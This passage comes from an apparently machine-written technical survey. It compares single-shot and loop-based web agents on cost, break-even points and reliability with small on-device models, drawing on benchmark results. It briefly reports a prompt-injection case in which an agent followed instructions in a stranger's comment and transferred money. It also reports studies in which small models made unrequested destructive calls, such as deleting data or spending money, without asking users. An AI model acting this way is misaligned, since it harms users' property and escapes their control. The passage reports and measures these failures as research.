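This example uses Baya's averages and assumes that the site's API already exists, that later requests change only the program's inputs, and that the stored program calls no model, so r is zero. Compared with ReAct using the API, the break-even point is 0.70/0.34, or just over 2, so the program is cheaper from the third task. Compared with ReAct using only the browser, it is cheaper from the fifth.

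The same formula works for time. If running the finished program takes 20 of Baya's 327 seconds and writing it takes the other 307, the break-even point against ReAct with the API is 307/(87 − 20) ≈ 4.6 tasks, so the program saves time from the fifth task. Against the browser-only agent, it saves time from the eighth.

Building the API can cost far more than writing any one program. If a developer spent ten hours on it at $60 an hour, recovering the $600 would take more than 1,700 further runs at a saving of $0.34 each. That cost can be spread across many users and programs, so building an API makes more sense for a popular shop than for a site that one person visits twice a year.

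Automatic preparation is cheaper. Winston and colleagues' system needs 25 to 90 minutes per site to generate its tools, and Zhong and colleagues recovered the cost of crawling a site after 39 to 101 tasks. Those tasks could all be different, because the crawl produces a map of the site rather than a plan for a single request. But both methods use a model to process material from the live site, so hostile text could end up in the tools.

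Other published break-even points vary widely, mostly because they depend on how many tokens the alternative uses. *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (2026) replaced parts of long agent tasks with programs, which reduced the average number of model calls from 23.6 to 5.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A single reuse recovered the tokens used for compilation. In *Compiled AI* (2026), the alternative was one short model call of 552 tokens, so it took about 17 transactions to recover the 9,600 tokens used for compilation. *AgentPRO* (2026), which optimizes agent workflows using records of earlier runs, estimates a break-even point of about 462 runs. Collecting those records took 35 million tokens, and each later run saved about 76,000.

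Reuse doesn't help if the task recurs too rarely. In *Compiling Agent Traces*, three workflows needed 31, 41 and 50 runs to break even, but the test data contained only 27, 24 and 25 requests for them, respectively. The cost formula in *Agentic Compilation* (2026) assumes that the model runs once no matter how often the program runs, which holds only while the site stays the same. If a redesign breaks the program before it breaks even, the savings won't have covered the cost of compiling it, and the agent has to compile it again.

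An agent can reuse part of a plan for tasks that are similar but not identical. In *Agentic Plan Caching*, Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025) stored plan templates from completed tasks and had a small model adapt them to new requests. This reduced costs by 50% and time by 27% on average. Rerunning a finished program saves far more, but it requires the user to make the same request again.

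## Reliability, and how it changes with small models

An observation-loop agent can notice and correct mistakes, but every extra inference is a chance to make another one. A single-shot agent can't correct its mistakes, but it has only one output to get right. A capable model usually gains from a loop because it makes few mistakes and corrects most of them. A small model, with up to about ten billion parameters so that it can run on the user's own device, makes more mistakes and corrects a smaller share of them.

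The single-shot design might be the better choice for small models. Mint Security calls its single-shot agent "reliable on small models", but gives no success rates for ordinary tasks. Other studies offer better evidence, though most of it is indirect and some of it contradicts the claim.

### A ten-step example

Suppose that a task takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p. Each inference also has a probability f of producing output that the software can't parse, which ends the attempt. A loop notices and repairs a share r of its wrong steps. If the steps are independent, the chances of finishing the task are:

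single-shot = (1 − f) · p^n

loop = [(1 − f) · (p + (1 − p) · r)]^n

The single-shot agent risks malformed output once, and the loop risks it at every step. For ten steps, a strong and a weak model might compare like this:

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Step accuracy (p) | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Share of errors repaired (r) | 80% | 20% |
| Malformed output per inference (f) | 0% | 3% |
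| Single-shot success | 60% | 19% |
| Loop success | 90% | 21% |

The inputs are illustrative, not measured. For the strong model, repairs raise the effective accuracy of each step from 0.95 to 0.99. For the weak model, they raise it from 0.85 to 0.88, but malformed output lowers that to about 0.854. If malformed output rose from 3% to 4%, the single-shot agent would be slightly ahead.

The length of the task matters far more to the weak model than the choice of design. With three steps instead of ten, it would succeed about 60% of the time with either one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same compounding to calculate the length H at which a model's chance of success falls to s:

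H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At even odds (s = 0.5), a step accuracy of 0.99 is enough for 68 steps, 0.95 for 13, and 0.85 for only 4.

The example favours the single-shot agent by giving both designs the same step accuracy, because a model that can see the results of earlier steps usually chooses the next one better. It also favours the loop by assuming that a mistake doesn't make later ones more likely and that all mistakes can be repaired, even though a loop can't take back a message it has sent.

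For models larger than these, looking at results usually seems worth the risk. *MobilityBench* (2026) found that ReAct generally completed more route-planning tasks than agents that plan first, but used about 35% more input tokens.

### How small models fail in loops

Malformed calls are a common problem. In a developer's test described in agentic-kernel's *model-ondevice long-run multi-step E2E report* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters got the format wrong in 17 of 111 outputs, always by putting the tool's name in the wrong field. The software returned an error message each time, and the model corrected itself. The developer later changed the parser to accept the mistake, which eliminated the retries. Software can therefore remove much of this risk, although it can't verify that a well-formed call is the right one.

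Small models also repeat actions. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) examined the calls that 11 open models with up to 8 billion parameters made to simulated services such as a file system, a travel agency and a messaging app. The main set has 200 conversations, and the reference solutions contain 1,142 calls. Falcon3-3B repeated a lookup 334 times when nothing had changed since the previous one. Falcon3-7B repeated 71 actions that take effect each time, such as posting a message.

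Other models made too few function calls. Granite-3.2-8B made none in 120 of the turns that required one. When the function a model needed was missing, the model often called a different one that deleted data, contacted someone or spent money. Llama-xLAM-2-8B, the most successful of the 11 models, made 104 unrequested calls of this kind in the 200 conversations designed around a missing function. On a website, a small model that can't find the right button might press a wrong one.

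A model can also lose track of its goal. The agentic-kernel developer asked Gemma and a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model to look up the populations of several cities and add them. Both models always succeeded with two cities. With three less familiar cities, both looked up the first two, skipped the third and invented its population. This is weak evidence, since the developer was testing its own software on four toy tasks. The models also ran at a setting that makes them answer almost identically each time, so 24 repetitions of a task provide little more evidence than one.

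Sinha and colleagues studied the same weakness in a more controlled way. They gave models a list of words with a number assigned to each. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right. But when the models answered without written reasoning, even the best one, which had 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones.

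The researchers then edited the models' earlier answers to contain more or fewer errors. The more errors a model's history contained, the more new ones it made, even in models of over 200 billion parameters. A loop can therefore do worse after an error than the independence formula predicts. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, and deleting earlier turns from the context helped models that don't reason.

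Deleting old turns may be necessary anyway, because small models often have small context windows. Mint Security gives the original Gemini Nano's window as 32,768 tokens. With the sizes used above for speed (3,000 tokens of instructions and 5,000 per page), five pages bring the total to 28,000 tokens, and a sixth doesn't fit. An agent comparing headphones could lose the first product page before opening the sixth, and might then go back to reread it. With a shorter page format of 1,000 tokens per page, the same window would hold 29 pages.

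### Single-turn and multi-turn scores

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calls, allows a rough comparison between one inference and many. In its single-turn tasks, the model receives a request with descriptions of the available functions and writes all the calls at once. In the multi-turn tasks, a user makes several requests in a row, and the model sees the result of each call before choosing the next.

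The scores below come from *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) and *TinyLLM* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, 2025). The single-turn ranges cover two groups of tasks.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81–84% | 30.8% | *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70–85% | 7.4% | *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B* |
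| Ministral-3-8B | 74–79% | 15.0% | *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B* |
| Gemma-3-4B | 60–64% | 0.5% | *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B* |
| xLAM-2-3B | 81–88% | 55.6% | Haque and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63–80% | 16.9% | Haque and colleagues |
| TinyAgent-1.1B | 20–39% | 0% | Haque and colleagues |

Every model does far worse over several turns. This is the best support available for Mint Security's claim, but the two columns use different tasks, and the multi-turn tasks are longer. Kovalenko and Redchych counted 1,142 calls in 200 conversations, or about 5.7 per conversation. A model that got 84% of calls right would complete about 0.84^5.7 ≈ 37% of conversations, which is not far above Qwen3-8B's 30.8%. Length could therefore explain most of that model's decline, and a single-shot agent would have to write just as many calls.

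The same calculation predicts about 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, but the model scored 7.4%. Length can't explain a drop that large, so the model seems to have had trouble with the multi-turn setting itself. The estimate is rough because some single-turn tasks require more than one call. Scores also depend on the test setup. In Kovalenko and Redchych's run, Qwen3-8B scored 41.4% on the multi-turn tasks.

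Training for tool use narrows the gap considerably. xLAM-2-3B, which was trained this way, scored 55.6% on the multi-turn tasks, well above general models more than twice its size. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 84.9% on single-turn tasks and 56.3% on multi-turn tasks after reinforcement learning. The best small model in Kovalenko and Redchych's study, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, scored 70.1%, compared with 64.9% for Anthropic's much newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. Small models can therefore be good at loops, at least with functions like the ones in this test.

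However, the leaderboard checks only whether the services end up in the right state and return the right results. Kovalenko and Redchych also counted any conversation with an unrequested destructive call or a repeated write as a failure, because a loop can't repair these mistakes. They classed a call as destructive if it deleted data, reached other people, moved money or acted in the physical world. Under this stricter scoring, Llama-xLAM-2-8B fell to 53.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 59.1%.

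Eight models received descriptions that stated which functions only read data and which were destructive, but these labels didn't measurably change any model's behaviour. The models also rarely asked for permission, even when a simulated user was ready to answer. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, no model completed more than six with the user's approval for every such call. A developer who wants the agent to ask first therefore has to build the confirmation step into the software.

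### Early on-device agents

As early as 2024, *AutoDroid-V2* proposed that a small model running on a phone should write one script for a whole task instead of choosing each tap separately. It argued that working step by step might not meet the practical needs of on-device agents, and that writing scripts could make better use of small models' coding ability.

TinyAgent, another project from 2024, developed small models to call functions on a user's own device. Its 1.1-billion-parameter model did badly on the Berkeley leaderboard even in a single turn. Haque and colleagues found that it produced almost no correct calls, and that most of its points came from declining to act when no function was suitable. Its overall score was almost identical to that of TinyLlama, a general model of the same size. TinyAgent's training may not have matched the leaderboard's format, in which case the score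 is a poor measure of how well it handled the functions it was built for.

A similar mismatch affected Phi-4-mini in Kovalenko and Redchych's study. The software that converts the model's output into function calls found no usable calls, and the model scored zero. Small models may depend on a particular format, so a score near zero doesn't always mean the model couldn't do the task.

### How much a small model can plan at once

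A single-shot agent also has to keep track of the whole task while it writes its output. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models several words in one turn and asking for the total of the numbers assigned to them. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tried, including the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, could reliably handle more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176.

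The limit may be less strict for tool calls, because a planner can leave intermediate results for the software to fill in. But the result suggests that a single-shot agent should let its model reason before it writes the calls, though the reasoning takes time on a slow device. In Kovalenko and Redchych's tests, the Qwen3 models that reasoned first wrote about 400 tokens per step, while the xLAM models wrote about 30.

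The strongest evidence that a small model can plan comes from Wei, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond ReAct*. They trained Qwen3 models to turn a request into a complete plan that specifies which tools to use and which results each tool needs. The training began with 3,000 example plans and continued with reinforcement learning, which rewarded plans that matched a reference solution. They then tested the planners on StableToolBench, a set of tasks that involve calling APIs but no web browsing:

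| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with ReAct | 48.2% |
| Trained Qwen3-1.7B planner | 51.9% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B planner | 56.3% |
| Trained Qwen3-8B planner | 59.8% |
| GPT-3.5 with tree search | 66.7% |
| GPT-4 with tree search | 70.3% |

The 8-billion-parameter planner did better than GPT-4 with ReAct, a much larger model running in a loop, and even the smallest planner was slightly ahead of it. But GPT-4o, also a large model, carried out the plans, so the result doesn't show how well an agent would do if it ran entirely on a small model. GPT-4 with ReAct was also a weak baseline, since it did barely better than GPT-3.5 with ReAct, at 47.9%. Tree search, which explores several sequences of calls, did better than any of the trained planners even with GPT-3.5, but it took many more inferences than the 8-billion-parameter planner's agent, which needed about 2.3 per task.

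The trained planners also became much less accurate as tasks got harder. On easy tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model produced exactly the reference plan 80.3% of the time. On hard tasks, which offered more tools and required more of them, it did so 31.9% of the time. The 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 75.6% to 21.8%. GPT-4o, which had no training on this kind of plan, fell from 63.5% to 9.8%. Exact matching is a strict measure because a different plan might also work. On hard tasks, the small models usually chose the right tools but made more mistakes in connecting them.

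Without such training, a preset plan can hurt a small model's performance. *SGG-ReflAct* (2026) compared agents running on Llama-3.1-8B. On one benchmark, the model scored 11.8% with a preset plan and 18.5% with ReAct, but the margins of error were wide enough that the difference could be chance. The two designs tied on another benchmark.

*On-device agentic capability & reliability* (2026), from agentic-kernel, found the opposite with its city populations. Writing a plan first raised the share of valid runs from 0% to 69% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 50% to 81% for the 4-billion-parameter one. The developer ran each task only four times. The agents were still loops, because the software put the plan back into the prompt at every step and the model saw each result. The improvement seems to have come from reminding the model of the remaining steps, which a loop can do without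 giving up its observations.

Running the task several times and taking the most common answer can also improve reliability. In the developer's tests, voting over five runs raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 73% to 100% on one task, though the 100% comes from only three votes. Voting suits only tasks that are safe to repeat.

### NOVA with a small vision model

NOVA offers a test closer to real browsing. Foerster and colleagues ran NOVA with the 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS, which can also operate a computer in an ordinary loop. In NOVA, UI-TARS only reads the screen, and a much larger model writes the plan in advance.

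The paper reports that NOVA improved the performance of small open models by up to 19%. This is a relative gain, from 24.4% to 29.0%, and it compares three attempts by NOVA with one run of the loop. Both percentages also include 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as solved by default because no script can check them. Without those tasks, the results are:

| Agent | Tasks solved, out of 339 |
|---|---|
| UI-TARS in a loop, one run | 60 (17.7%) |
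| NOVA, one attempt | 51 (15.0%) |
| NOVA, best of three attempts | 77 (22.7%) |

The paper's breakdown by application adds up to 58 for the loop, but its total and success rate both give 60. With one attempt each, NOVA solved nine fewer tasks than the loop, a difference small enough to be chance. The loop might also have solved more than 60 with three runs. The figures therefore don't show that planning ahead made the small model more reliable, though they do show that a good plan can make up for most of what is lost by choosing actions without first looking at the screen.

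Most of the credit for that belongs to the planner. Foerster and colleagues tried nine planners with UI-TARS on 17 tasks that its loop had already solved:

| Planner | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 70.6% |
| Grok-4 | 29.4% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17.6% | 35.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5% | 35.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.5% | 29.4% |
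| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.2% | 29.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 11.8% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 23.5% |

Each task accounts for about six percentage points, so small differences in score mean little. GPT-5's large lead appears only after repeated attempts. Both Gemini models and Claude wrote nearly the same plan each time, so trying again seldom helped. Weaker planners left out branches for unexpected screens or had no good strategy for navigating a complicated program.

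Changing the vision model made almost no difference to NOVA's success rate. On the 60 tasks that the UI-TARS loop had solved, NOVA succeeded within five attempts on 39 with UI-TARS, 40 with a 32-billion-parameter model and 41 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A small model can therefore serve as NOVA's vision model about as well as a large one. But Foerster and colleagues didn't test a small planner, and even the weakest planners they tested were much too large for an ordinary laptop.

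A fixed plan also loses more when it replaces a stronger loop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 OSWorld tasks in a loop. With Claude as the vision model, NOVA solved 28% of those on the first attempt, compared with 42% of the 60 tasks that the UI-TARS loop solved. This fits the ten-step example, in which the strong model loses the most when it can't make repairs, although the tasks that only Claude could solve were probably also harder.

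### Which plans suit a small model

A small model is most likely to succeed when it writes a short list of calls for a page that is already open, such as filling in an address form and pressing "Save". The labels are in the prompt, the context doesn't grow, and the model has to produce valid output only once. General models with 4 to 8 billion parameters got roughly 60% to 85% of the leaderboard's single-turn tasks right. At those rates the user would still want to check the list before it runs, but checking four calls is quick.

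Small models are poorly suited to writing long plans without seeing the page. Even open models with over 100 billion parameters had difficulty writing NOVA's branching plans and usually failed on the first attempt. Small models write their best plans after reading the page, but this exposes on-device agents to prompt injection. Mint Security's single-shot agent had read the page before planning when it followed instructions in a stranger's comment and transferred money.

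A typed API could make page-blind planning easier for a small model. The headphones program needs only two operations and a comparison, which is closer to Wei and colleagues' easy tasks than to a NOVA plan. The model would also need a way to find the right operations, since GitLab's documentation alone is more than ten times as long as a 32,768-token window. Chow and colleagues tested Baya only with larger models, so we don't know how well a small one would do.

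Foerster and colleagues suggest dividing the work instead. A large model in a data centre writes the plan from the user's request, and a small model on the user's computer reads the screen. The company that runs the large model then never sees the user's pages. The user still has to share the request with that company, and needs an internet connection for the planning step.
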